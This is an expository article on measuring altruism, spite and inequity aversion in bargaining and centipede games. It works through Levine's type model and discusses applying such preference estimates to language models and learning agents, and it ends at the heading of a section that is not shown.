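# Altruism and Spite in AI Agents Playing Sequential Bargaining Games

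## The games and the preferences read from them

In a sequential bargaining game, two players divide a sum by moving one after the other, each knowing the moves so far. Economists have paid volunteers to play such games in laboratories since the early 1980s, mostly to find out whether people care about anything besides their own earnings. The experimenter sets the payoffs, works out what a player who wanted only money would do, and compares that with what the volunteers do. Some volunteers give money away, and some turn money down so that the other player loses money too. Economists use the size of the sacrifice and its effect on the other player to estimate how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff. A positive or negative weight is called an other-regarding preference.

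Researchers have since put AI agents into the same games: language models that receive the rules as text and reply with a move, agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and populations of simple programs that a simulation copies or discards according to their earnings. In this literature, altruism means accepting a lower payoff to raise another player's, while spite means accepting one to lower another player's, but not as a deterrent or an investment in later gains. A single move is rarely enough to establish either, because generous offers and angry-looking rejections usually have several possible explanations, and much of the research tries to distinguish between them.

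### Four games and their selfish solutions

Backward induction gives the benchmark for each game. It finds the best choice at the last move, assumes the player will make it, and works back one move at a time to the start. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that no player would want to abandon at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

The dictator game has a single move. One player divides a sum, say $10, and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator keeps all $10. The game involves no bargaining, so it is a useful control for the other games.

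In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a pie, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) analyses a version in which proposers divide $10 in steps of five cents. A selfish responder prefers five cents to nothing, so a selfish proposer demands at least $9.95. If the pie has size 1 and the proposer can offer any share s of it, the only subgame-perfect outcome is an offer of zero, which the responder accepts.

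The alternating-offer game lets the responder reject a proposal and make a counterproposal, but the pie shrinks after each rejection. In a three-round example, the pie falls from $10 to $5 after one rejection and to $2.50 after two. Ann proposes in rounds one and three, and Ben proposes in round two. If both players are entirely selfish, Ben would accept next to nothing in round three, so Ann can count on $2.50. Ben therefore has to offer her $2.50 in round two, which leaves him $2.50. In round one, Ann offers Ben $2.50 and keeps $7.50, and Ben accepts. If the game has only two rounds, Ben makes the last proposal and could take the whole $5, so Ann has to offer him $5 of the original $10, which is an equal split. If the pie keeps halving with no last round, the share v that a proposer keeps satisfies v = 1 − v/2, so v is two-thirds. An equal split in this game may therefore result from selfish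 play alone. An early rejection may also be selfish, if the responder expects to do better with a counterproposal. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money only if they end up with less than they were offered.

The centipede game replaces offers with a growing pile of money. Two players take turns, and at each turn the mover either takes the larger part of the pile, which ends the game, or passes, which enlarges the pile and hands the choice to the other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the experiment that most later work refers to. In their four-move version the taker gets 80% of the pile, and every pass doubles it:

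| Move | Who decides | Taker gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| 3 | Player 1 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Player 2 | $3.20 | $0.80 |

If player 2 passes at move 4, player 1 receives $6.40 and player 2 receives $1.60. A selfish player 2 takes instead, because taking pays $3.20. Player 1 foresees this and takes $1.60 at move 3 rather than pass and receive $0.80. The same reasoning applies at moves 2 and 1, so player 1 takes $0.40 at the first move, and the two players receive a total of $0.50 out of a possible $8.

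People do not play these games as theory predicts selfish players would. Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* notes that people in experiments share money with others who have no say in the allocation. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 ultimatum game offers from nine sets of experiments. Of these offers, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the pie and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Responders often rejected the low offers. Large stakes made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, the pie equalled about three months' income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%. In McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede experiments, the first player took on the first move in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher payoffs, according to EconPort, an online teaching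 resource for experimental economics. Engineering & Science (1994), the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, reported that only one of the 138 subjects took at every chance.

### Writing regard for others as a formula

To say how far a player departs from selfishness, one needs a function that turns a pair of payoffs into a single number, such that the player behaves as if maximising it. Write x for the player's own payoff and y for the other's. The simplest choice is linear:

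U = x + b·y

A selfish player has b = 0, an altruistic one a positive b and a spiteful one a negative b. Levine adopts this form and keeps b between −1 and 1, so that no player puts more weight, positive or negative, on an opponent's dollar than on their own. A player with b = 0.3 would give up $1 if the opponent gained more than about $3.33, and one with b = −0.25 would do so if the opponent lost more than $4.

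Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, and the linear form cannot express it, because b stays the same whoever is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt use two weights instead. For two players,

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures the loss from being behind, often called envy, and β the loss from being ahead, often called guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away to narrow the lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind with α = 4 would pay $1 to cut the other's payoff by $1.25, and they think some experimental subjects have values that high. They also believe some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but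 they leave these people out because they hardly affect the equilibria in the games studied.

Charness and Rabin let the weight depend on conduct as well as on position. In their function a player values

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

where w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind, and falls by a further amount θ if the other has misbehaved. Different ranges of ρ and σ reproduce the rival theories. If both are negative the player is competitive and likes a high payoff relative to the other's. With σ negative and ρ positive the player is averse to inequality; Fehr and Schmidt's function is this case, with σ = −α and ρ = β. When both are positive and ρ is the larger, the player wants to raise everyone's payoff but cares most about whoever has less, a pattern that Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences.

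The term θ is a crude version of reciprocity, the tendency to treat others according to how they behave or what sort of people they seem to be. Levine builds reciprocity in differently. Each player has a private coefficient a of basic regard for others, and the effective weight on a particular opponent's payoff is

b = (own a + λ × opponent's a) / (1 + λ)

with λ, the reciprocity weight, between 0 and 1. Take a mildly spiteful player with a = −0.1 and λ = 0.5. Against an opponent whose own coefficient is −0.9, b comes to about −0.37; against one with a coefficient of 0.3 it is slightly positive. The same person will pay to hurt the one opponent and would, if the price were low enough, pay to help the other. Since nobody sees an opponent's coefficient, players have to guess it from earlier moves.

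Psychologists measure much the same thing without a game. Social value orientation, or SVO, is a score for the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own, and Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define it in just those terms, as weights in a joint utility function. The usual instrument comes from Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. A respondent makes six choices, each along a line of possible allocations. In one of them the respondent picks any x from 50 to 100 to keep, and another person gets 150 − x. The score is an angle:

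SVO = arctan[(mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50)]

Someone who always maximised the other's payoff would score about 61 degrees, a consistent individualist between −8 and 8, and someone who always maximised their lead over the other about −16. Murphy and colleagues class scores above 57.15 as altruistic, from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. Across the measures they tried on a small sample at a European university, about 59% of people were prosocial and 35% individualistic. The angle does not reliably separate people who want equal payoffs, who score 37.48, from those who want the largest total, who can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91. This distinction matters for bargaining, and Murphy and colleagues added nine items to capture it. The score also only partly predicts behaviour when another player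 can respond or choose too. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 100 subjects, its correlation with cooperation was 0.239.

### What a rejection implies

These formulas apply to an ultimatum game responder who is offered a share s of a pie of size 1. Rejection leaves both players with zero, so the responder rejects whenever accepting has negative utility.

With a linear weight, accepting is worth s + b(1 − s). This is negative when

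b < −s/(1 − s)

or, turned round, a responder with a negative b rejects every offer below −b/(1 − b). As b stays above −1, that threshold stays below one half, and offers of half the pie or more always go through.

With Fehr and Schmidt's function, a responder who gets less than half is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). This is negative when

s < α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold rises quickly with α and then flattens. It is 0.2 at α = 1/3 and 0.3 at α = 0.75, and it approaches 0.5 as α grows but never reaches it.

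Suppose now that a responder turns down 20% of the pie. On the linear reading, b lies below −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. On the envy reading, α exceeds 0.2/0.6, or one third. Other offers give other bounds:

| Offer the responder rejects | Implied spite | Implied envy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | b below −0.11 | α above 0.125 |
| 20% | b below −0.25 | α above 0.33 |
| 30% | b below −0.43 | α above 0.75 |
| 40% | b below −0.67 | α above 2 |

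A longer series of offers cannot show whether a player is envious or spiteful. A player who is behind and has envy α values (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing by 1 + α gives x − [α/(1 + α)]·y, which is the linear function with b = −α/(1 + α). For example, α = 1/3 gives b = −0.25. So for every degree of envy, there is a degree of spite that produces the same acceptances and rejections at every offer up to an equal split, and above an equal split both kinds of player accept.

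Spite and inequality aversion predict different choices only when the player is ahead. Suppose a player with $10 can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the money held by another player, who has $6. A spiteful player with b = −0.25 would do it, because destroying the $5 is worth $1.25 to them and costs $1. A player who dislikes inequality would refuse, because the gap would widen from $4 to $8. The ultimatum game has no such move. Some theorists do not distinguish the two preferences. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) treats aversion to being behind as equivalent to spite, so what it calls "spite" would be envy in Fehr and Schmidt's terms.

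Reciprocity also fits the same rejection of a 20% offer. In Charness and Rabin's function, a responder with σ = 0 gives no weight to a richer player's payoff as long as that player behaves decently. If the responder counts a 20% offer as misbehaviour, the weight falls to −θ, and the responder rejects the offer whenever θ is above one third. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* builds a theory on a similar idea, that people get angry at anyone who turns out not to be even minimally altruistic. He claims that the theory accounts for the many equal offers with more plausible parameter values than Levine's model or Fehr and Schmidt's needs.

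Charness and Rabin's main complaint about the earlier evidence was that it did not separate reducing inequality from retaliating. In the standard games, players can destroy money in a way that reduces inequality only after someone has given them a reason to retaliate, and the only destruction that makes sense there also reduces inequality. They therefore ran 29 simple games, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions, and varied the two motives separately. Few subjects gave up money to reduce a richer player's payoff, and subjects lowered the other player's payoff more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it. About half made sacrifices that left them further behind, if the sacrifice was small and the total gain large. Subjects were noticeably more willing to lower the other player's payoff when that player had acted selfishly.

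This counts against inequality aversion as the usual reason for rejections, but Charness and Rabin say they have not conclusively disproved it, since people differ and Fehr and Schmidt's account requires only about 40% of them to dislike inequality. Without its reciprocity term, the utility function Charness and Rabin favour cannot produce a rejection in the ultimatum game.

### What an offer implies, and the dictator comparison

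A third party who sees a proposer offer 40% cannot tell whether the proposer is generous or is entirely selfish and expects lower offers to fail. Suppose that a fraction q of responders have α = 2 and reject anything below 0.4, while the rest accept any offer. An offer of 0.4 earns the proposer 0.6 for certain, and an offer of zero earns 1 − q on average. If q is above 0.4, the selfish proposer does best to offer 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt show more generally that a proposer whose β is below one half will offer exactly the responder's threshold if she knows it, and will balance the size of the offer against the risk of refusal if she does not. Only a proposer whose β is above one half offers an equal split out of preference alone.

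In the dictator game, the responder cannot reject the offer, so the proposer has no rejection to fear. If an agent offers $4 out of $10 as an ultimatum proposer but gives away only $1 as a dictator, then about $3 of the ultimatum offer was meant to avoid rejection. An agent that gives $4 in both games has shown no sign of a strategic motive. This comparison assumes that the games differ only in the responder's veto, which needs checking for a language model because it reads a differently worded description of each game.

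A dictator who gives nothing may still be altruistic. In the usual game, giving $1 costs the dictator $1, so anyone whose linear weight b is below 1 keeps everything, even someone who would give up $1 to bring another person $5. Fehr and Schmidt's function has the dictator give half when β exceeds one half and nothing when β is smaller. Some people give amounts between nothing and half, which fits neither formula, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some dictator experiments suggest a nonlinear aversion to being ahead. The comparison is therefore better for detecting strategic offers than for measuring altruism.

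Dictator play also helps explain why people reject offers. If they refuse low offers out of a concern for fairness, those who refuse most should be generous dictators, but if they refuse out of spite, those same people should give nothing. Earlier experiments found both kinds of people. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe account for both with a utility function that adds a moral term to Fehr and Schmidt's two terms. In the moral term, the player gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if the other player adopted the same strategy. They prove that, as long as κ is less than 1, a player rejects positive offers if and only if α is positive. Moral concern alone therefore never leads to a rejection, but a higher κ raises the lowest offer that players with moderate α will accept.

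In a three-type model estimated from an existing laboratory data set, two of the types had positive rejection thresholds, but one would give nothing as a dictator and the other would give a substantial share. The predicted thresholds are well below those in earlier studies, and the exercise is presented as qualitative. It does show that we can infer little about a player's other behavior from a rejection.

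### What a pass implies

Passing in the centipede game looks like a gift, and at the last move it almost certainly is one if the player understands the rules. Player 2 receives $1.60 instead of $3.20, and player 1 gains $5.60. If player 2 puts a linear weight b on player 1's payoff, passing is worthwhile when b exceeds 1.60/5.60, or 2/7. The same threshold applies earlier in the game if the mover is sure that the opponent will take next, because each pass then lowers the mover's payoff by two units and raises the opponent's by seven. In the later rounds of McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, by Levine's count, 18% of the second players who reached the last move passed.

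A pass before the last move may have nothing to do with altruism. Player 1 at move 3 can take $1.60. If she passes, she gets $6.40 if player 2 also passes and $0.80 otherwise, so a selfish player 1 passes if she thinks player 2 has more than a one in seven chance of passing. At the observed rate of 18%, passing would have earned her about $1.81 on average, so a selfish player with accurate beliefs would have passed. At earlier moves, a selfish player can have reason to pass even if her opponent is also selfish. Engineering & Science explained that a selfish player has an interest in pretending to be an altruist for a while, and a selfish opponent who believes the pretence may pass once in the hope of exploiting the supposed altruist a move later.

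McKelvey and Palfrey modelled this as a game of incomplete information. If players believe there is a small chance of facing an altruist, then in equilibrium they randomise in the early rounds, and the probability of taking rises as the pile grows. A few real altruists, or just the belief that they exist, can therefore explain many passes by selfish players.

The remaining possible explanation for passing is error. EconPort lists experimenting with different strategies and pressing the wrong key, and failure to reason backwards could be added. Errors would also tend to become rarer as they become more expensive. Passing costs at most $0.20 at move 1 and $1.60 at move 4, so purely selfish but careless players would also take more often towards the end. The rising rate of taking is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the others.

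Changing the payoffs works better. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, kept the total constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Passing then creates no wealth, and a player with any b below 1 has the same interests as a selfish one. Taking at once is also the fair outcome, so an inequality-averse player has no reason to pass. Subjects still often failed to play the equilibrium. Those failures must come from mistakes or the expectation of mistakes, and the same mistakes presumably occur when the total grows. Altruism probably still matters more in the growing version. Summarising three decades of experiments, Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, says that people mostly stop at the first opportunity when the total is constant and overwhelmingly do not when it increases. But the larger reward for being trusted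 could also produce that contrast.

### What "preference" means for an AI agent

None of the formulas refers to feelings. A weight of −0.25 summarises a set of choices, and envy, guilt and spite are names for parameters. Researchers can therefore apply the formulas to software without any claim about what, if anything, the software experiences, but the choices have different causes in each kind of agent.

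A language model is first trained to continue text, mostly written by people, and then trained further to shape its replies. The researcher describes the game in a prompt and takes the model's move from its reply. The payoffs are usually only numbers in the prompt, so an altruistic choice means accepting a smaller number for the model's own side. Models often pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptance on one run and a rejection on the next. A preference weight estimated for a model therefore describes how often it makes each choice under a particular wording.

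In reinforcement learning, an agent plays many rounds and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a reward its designer has specified. If the designer sets the reward to x + b·y, the preference is built in, and the open question is whether the learnt behaviour matches it. If the reward is the agent's own payoff alone, the agent may still make costly rejections, either because rejecting raises its payoff in later rounds or because it saw too few low offers in training to learn how to respond to them. Neither kind of rejection is spite in the sense defined above, though an observer could not tell them from spite in a single game.

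Agents in evolutionary simulations are simpler still. Each has a fixed rule, such as an amount to offer and a minimum to accept, or a preference parameter like b that determines its moves. Rules that earn more are copied more often. The programmer knows every agent's parameter exactly but does not know in advance which parameters will spread.

The selfish solution is not a standard of good play for any of these agents. Ismail makes this point about a hypothetical AI player that outperforms people in some games and never loses to them in any. In a centipede game of ten or more moves, an AI that followed backward induction would take at the first move. Ismail reads the experiments as showing that it would earn significantly less than ordinary people who pass until the later stages.

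## Inferring hidden types from human play: Levine's model

A single rejection or pass can have several motives, but a researcher can estimate preferences from one game and check whether they predict play in another. In 1998, Levine estimated how altruism and spite vary across a population from play in the ultimatum game, then asked whether people with those preferences would play the centipede game as McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects had.

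In the formula given earlier, the effective weight b combines a player's private coefficient a with the opponent's, weighted by λ. The distribution of a in the population is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on). If λ is above zero, players care about their opponent's type, so every move is a signal of the mover's type. A proposer who demands $7 out of $10 looks more spiteful than one who demands $5, so the responder puts less weight on that proposer's money. Responders who accept a large demand tend to be kinder, and an altruistic proposer who realises this is less keen to make one.

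To predict play, Levine looks for a sequential equilibrium, in which every type does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule. Matthew Rabin had earlier modelled reciprocity as a response to unfair treatment, which requires defining a fair payoff for every game. In Levine's model, players care only whether the opponent is a nice person. He also assumes that subjects attach no value to money that goes back to the experimenter, such as a rejected $10.

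### Three types in the ultimatum data

Levine used data from *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991), which reports ultimatum games run in Israel, Yugoslavia, the United States and Japan. He kept only the last of the ten rounds because his theory describes people who have had time to learn the game. He pooled the countries, rescaled every pie to $10 and sorted the 130 demands into three groups, counting those from $4.75 to $5.25 as $5, those from $5.50 to $6.50 as $6, and all higher ones as $7.

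| Demand | Games | Share of proposers | Share of responders who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 37 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 67 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 26 | 20% | 65% |

He then assumes the population contains three types, which he calls altruistic, normal and spiteful. More altruistic people prefer lower demands, so he treats the 28% who demanded $5 as altruistic, the 52% who demanded $6 as normal and the 20% who demanded $7 as spiteful. Responders come from the same population, so they should divide in the same proportions.

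Everyone accepts the $5 demand. The acceptance rate of 82% for the $6 demand is close to 80%, which is the share of altruistic and normal people together. Levine therefore sets the rate at 80% and concludes that only the spiteful type rejects. At $7, the 65% who accept must be all the altruists plus another 37% of the population, or about 71% of the normal type. In equilibrium, people of one type can split like this only if they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting. For a normal responder, then, receiving $3 while the proposer gets $7 is worth exactly nothing:

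3 + 7b = 0, so b = −3/7, or about −0.43

### Why a single fixed weight fails

Suppose that λ is zero, so that people treat all opponents alike. Then b equals a, and the normal type has a = −3/7. But normal people also act as proposers, and the acceptance rates determine what each demand is worth to them:

- Demanding $6: 0.80 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43
- Demanding $7: 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71

They would demand $7, but the normal type in the data demands $6, so no sequential equilibrium with λ = 0 fits. Given the same acceptance rates, a proposer prefers the $6 demand only if b is at least −0.2, while the indifferent responder has b = −0.43. The normal type apparently has to be more spiteful as a responder than as a proposer.

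A positive λ allows for this, because the responder faces a proposer whose demand has just revealed spite. Levine uses λ = 0.45, with a = −0.22 for the normal type and −0.9 for the spiteful type. The normal responder's weight on a spiteful proposer is (−0.22 − 0.45 × 0.9) / 1.45, or −0.43, as required. The normal proposer's weight on the people who would accept a $6 demand is only about −0.16. These values only just fit, however. If the altruists have a coefficient of 0.29, which he later estimates from the centipede game, demanding $6 is worth about 4.27 to a normal proposer and demanding $7 about 4.25.

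Other values fit as well. The equilibrium conditions put the normal type's coefficient between −0.30 and −0.10, the spiteful type's below −0.73, and λ between 0.22 and 0.58. Levine found it hard to get λ below 0.35 or above 0.49, and he admits that he chose his values somewhat arbitrarily from the middle of the feasible range. The ultimatum data barely restrict the altruists' coefficient. He found equilibria with values from 0.1 to 0.9, because altruists throughout that range demand $5 and accept every offer made.

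The argument against λ = 0 also depends on very few games. Of the 26 responders who faced a $7 demand, 17 accepted. If only 15 had accepted, the rate would have been below 60%, and a normal proposer with a = −3/7 would have preferred to demand $6. Levine tried several other distributions of types with λ = 0 and none worked, but he tried them on the same data. Charness and Rabin's simple games are better evidence for some kind of reciprocity, because their subjects were more willing to lower the payoff of a player who had acted selfishly.

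### The same types in the centipede game

The centipede data come from the last five of ten rounds of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, in which player 1 has moves 1 and 3 and player 2 has moves 2 and 4.

| Move | Movers who passed | Who passes in Levine's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | All types |
| 2 | 51% | All altruists and some of the normal type |
| 3 | 25% | Altruists only (28%) |
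| 4 | 18% | Some of the altruists |

Only altruists pass at move 3, so a player 2 who reaches move 4 knows that she is facing one. By then, altruists make up 0.28/0.51, or 55%, of the remaining player 2s, but only 18% pass. Some altruists must therefore take while others pass, so they must be indifferent between the two, and their b must equal the last-move threshold of 2/7. When an altruist faces an altruist, both coefficients are the same and λ cancels out, so the altruists' a is also 2/7, or about 0.29. The ultimatum data had not determined this coefficient. Levine now has no free parameters left, so the three earlier moves test the model.

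At move 3, a normal player 1 puts a weight of about −0.13 on her opponent's payoff, given the mixture of altruists and normal players still in the game. Taking is therefore worth 1.60 − 0.13 × 0.40, or 1.55. If she passes, she has an 18% chance that her opponent also passes, which is worth 6.31 to her, and an 82% chance of an outcome worth 0.33. Passing is worth 1.40 on average, so she takes. The spiteful type then takes as well, which matches the data. At move 1, even a spiteful player does better by passing (0.49) than by taking (0.33), and nearly everyone did pass. The model fits move 2 less well. Some normal players passed there and others took, so both choices should be worth the same to them, but in the model passing is worth 0.85 and taking 0.76.

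Levine measures how well each theory fits by the average amount players lose when they depart from the play that is best for them under that theory. For selfish players, he works out the best play from how often opponents actually passed, rather than from backward induction. By that standard, a selfish player should have passed at every move except the last. Taking gave up an expected $0.62 at move 1, $0.38 at move 2 and $0.20 at move 3. Levine reports a loss of about 14.5 cents per player per game for the selfish theory and about 1.5 cents for his own. The entries in his table add up to about 2.2 cents for his model, since 1.5 cents is the loss from move 2 alone, but the gap between the theories is still large.

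The comparison makes his model look slightly better than it should. At the three earlier moves, taking and passing differ by at most 16 cents for the types he reports, so a wrong choice could never cost them much. On the other hand, he leaves the last move out of both totals, which works against his model because selfish players should never pass there. More impressively, coefficients from one group's ultimatum game gave the right choice at two moves of another group's centipede game and came close at the third.

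### How far the estimates can be trusted

Pooling data from different countries makes types harder to identify. Roth and colleagues found that bargaining outcomes differed between countries. Levine acknowledges that Americans generally demanded $5 and Israelis generally $6, and that the differences are statistically significant, but considers them small. In his model, though, a one-dollar difference separates an altruist from a normal person, so some of the variation he attributes to private types may be variation in national habits. Proposers in Pittsburgh also faced only responders in Pittsburgh, whose distribution of types may have differed from that of the pooled population.

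Behavior in the centipede game varied by group too. According to Engineering & Science, Caltech students took the money so quickly that there were very few data points for the late rounds. It therefore looks doubtful that one distribution of types holds for everyone, even among American students.

Reducing the data to three types and three demands also hides how irregular the responses were. One in five responders accepted a demand of $6.75, four in five accepted $7.50, and the only responder to face a demand of $9 accepted it. With so few games at each amount, this could easily be chance, but it makes a boundary between types hard to see.

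Another difficulty is that the model has several equilibria. With Levine's preferred values, everyone could demand $7, or everyone could demand $8, with only the spiteful type rejecting. He can rule out a common demand of $5, $6, $9 or $10, and he regards this much predictive power as normal for a signalling model. But which equilibrium people are playing matters for inferring their types, because demands reveal types only if different types make different demands. If everyone demands $7, an observer can't tell altruists from spiteful people from their demands.

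Levine next tried the same parameters on a public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker. Each player could keep a token worth 1 or contribute it, which paid a fixed return to every member of the group. A player contributes if her coefficient is above a cut-off that depends on the return and the size of the group.

| Return per player | Players | Cut-off for a | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
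| 0.30 | 4 | 1.13 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.38 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.17 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.06 | 24% |

With 28% of people at 0.29 and everyone else below zero, contributions should be 0%, 0%, 28% and 28%. (The cut-offs he prints seem to omit the term for the other players' average coefficient. Restoring it raises each cut-off by about 0.09 but changes none of these predictions.) The totals are close, but the 7% in the second row requires some altruists to have higher coefficients, and he eventually divides the altruists into three groups. Most contributors also gave only some of their tokens, which a linear utility function rules out except for people who are exactly indifferent. Since the subjects played repeatedly with the same partners, some may have contributed to encourage the others to do the same.

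A different public goods experiment, by Palfrey and Prisbrey, gives firmer support to the idea that people care about what the other player receives. Palfrey and Prisbrey had concluded that people enjoy giving regardless of how much good it does. Levine regrouped their data by the net cost of contributing. When that cost was 3 or 4 units, 18% contributed if a token paid each player 3, and 67% if it paid each player 15, so contributors evidently responded to the benefit.

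The weakest part of the estimates is the amount of spite, which surprised Levine. Against an opponent of unknown type, the spiteful fifth of his population would have an effective weight of about −0.69 and the normal type about −0.22. One person in five would therefore pay $1 to destroy $1.50 of a stranger's money. If destroying a dollar cost only 20 cents, the normal type would also pay, bringing the total to 72% of the population. Levine proposed experiments in which people could pay to destroy a stranger's money with no earlier move to retaliate against, and predicted that at least 20% would do so if the price was low enough.

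Experiments have found less spite than Levine's model predicts. Few of Charness and Rabin's subjects paid to reduce a richer player's payoff. Levine also knew of an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which four players could hurt one another in a one-shot game, and very few did. Dividing his spite coefficients by the number of opponents lowered the prediction, but not enough to match this result. He took the result as a sign that people retaliate for what an opponent has done, and not only because of what it reveals about the opponent's type. If so, many of the people he classifies as spiteful are not strictly spiteful, and would not reduce a stranger's payoff until they received a bad offer.

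Levine's linear model also predicts that no dictator ever gives anything, but many do. He suggests that very altruistic dictators are nearly indifferent and may choose at random, and he knows of no dictator experiment in which subjects could gain experience. A referee suggested connecting the games by announcing each person's dictator gift to their opponent before an ultimatum game. If the model is right, ungenerous dictators should then receive poor offers.

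### Selfish players who make mistakes

Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* that explanations of centipede play usually fall into two groups. Some appeal to regard for others, like Levine's model and McKelvey and Palfrey's account, in which players believe there is a small chance of facing an altruist. Others appeal to limits on people's ability to reason backwards from the end of the game.

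In a quantal response model, people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(μu), where u is its expected payoff and μ measures precision. Choices are random at μ = 0 and approach the best response as μ rises. In a quantal response equilibrium, players allow for each other's mistakes. If player 2 sometimes passes at the last move by accident, player 1 has a reason to pass at the move before it.

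Noise alone does not easily reproduce the four-move data. If all players are selfish and μ is just low enough for 18% of them to pass at the last move, the formula gives passing rates of about 70%, 72% and 55% at the first three moves, compared with actual rates of 92%, 51% and 25%. A value of μ chosen to fit all four moves at once would come closer overall. But selfish players who knew how often their opponents passed should still have passed more than half the time at move 3, whereas three-quarters of the actual players took.

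Level-k models relax a different assumption, that players correctly anticipate each other. A level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and so on. At move 3, a level-1 player 1 expects her opponent to take or pass with equal probability, so passing is worth (6.40 + 0.80)/2, or $3.60, and she passes. A level-1 player 2 takes at move 4, and a level-2 player 1 who foresees this takes at move 3. Purely self-interested people can therefore pass for several moves if they think their opponents reason less than they do. Passing at the last move is harder to explain. Only level-0 players would pass there, and only half the time, so they would have to be 36% of the player 2s who got that far to produce the observed 18%.

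In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these ideas in a new experiment with 192 participants at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. Each participant played six centipede games of six moves, with piles that grew linearly, grew exponentially or stayed constant. The researchers fitted a quantal response equilibrium, a hierarchy of reasoning levels in which only level 0 plays with noise, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid fitted best for each type of pile and for the pooled data, where its log-likelihood was −3,927, against −3,986 for quantal response and −4,270 for the hierarchy (closer to zero is better).

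None of these models contains a weight on the other player's payoff, and Hu and colleagues did not test one that does. Their result shows that noise and limited reasoning matter, but it does not rule out a role for altruism. It also shows how much an estimate can depend on the rest of the model. The estimated average level of reasoning was 1.25 without noise at the higher levels and 4.03 with it. A model that leaves out mistakes could distort an altruism coefficient just as badly by counting some errors as gifts.

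How an experimenter collects choices can also change them. Hu and colleagues had each participant play the games in three ways: move by move, by naming in advance the stage at which they would take, and by stating in advance a choice for every stage. Play ended on average at stage 4.00 when people named a stage and at 3.86 under the other two methods. The difference is small but statistically significant, and fixed regard for others cannot explain it, since the payoffs were the same throughout. However, Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found at most a subtle effect from a ten-second timer with a default move, and hardly any from replacing the game tree with a clock.

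Saponara and colleagues go further and try to replace the altruists altogether. Their model includes people who aim for their own largest payoff without considering what the opponent will do. As player 1 they always pass, and as player 2 they wait until the last move to take. Other players reason a few steps ahead but lean towards later, larger rewards. The model matches McKelvey and Palfrey's data most closely with an error rate of about 6% per step of reasoning. Since those who aim for the largest payoff take at the last move, any passing there has to come from other players' errors.

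Altruism is most convincing as an explanation of that last move. Levine's model has an advantage over the rival accounts because its coefficients also explain ultimatum rejections. A selfish responder who understands the payoffs has no reason to turn down $3, whatever they believe about the proposer, and it seems unlikely that 35% of experienced players would do so by accident.

### What a single AI model lacks

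Levine's method depends on differences between people. He can read a 65% acceptance rate as a mixture of types because it comes from 26 different games. If a researcher sends the same prompt to a language model 100 times and it accepts 65 times, the split comes from random variation in one model's replies, not from a mixture of kind and spiteful individuals. A collection of different models would have something like a distribution of types, but the researcher chooses which models to include and in what proportions, and the models have no common knowledge of that choice.

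An AI model that receives a single prompt also lacks the experience that Levine's human proposers had. They had played nine rounds against changing opponents before the round he used, so he could assume that they knew roughly how often each demand would succeed. The AI model may offer half the pie because it overestimates the risk of rejection, and a researcher who plugs the true acceptance rates into the equation would mistake this for generosity.

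The reciprocity weight λ cannot be inferred from games in which a model knows it is playing against a copy of itself. The opponent's coefficient then equals the model's own, so b equals a for any value of λ. To estimate λ, the researcher needs opponents that the model believes to be different from itself, and has to create that belief with a description or a history of moves.

In other respects, software is easier to study than people. A researcher can put the same model in both roles and show it every possible offer as many times as needed, starting afresh each time. The researcher can then measure the acceptance rate at each offer without assuming that proposers of different types make different demands.

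## Estimating the preferences of AI agents from their choices

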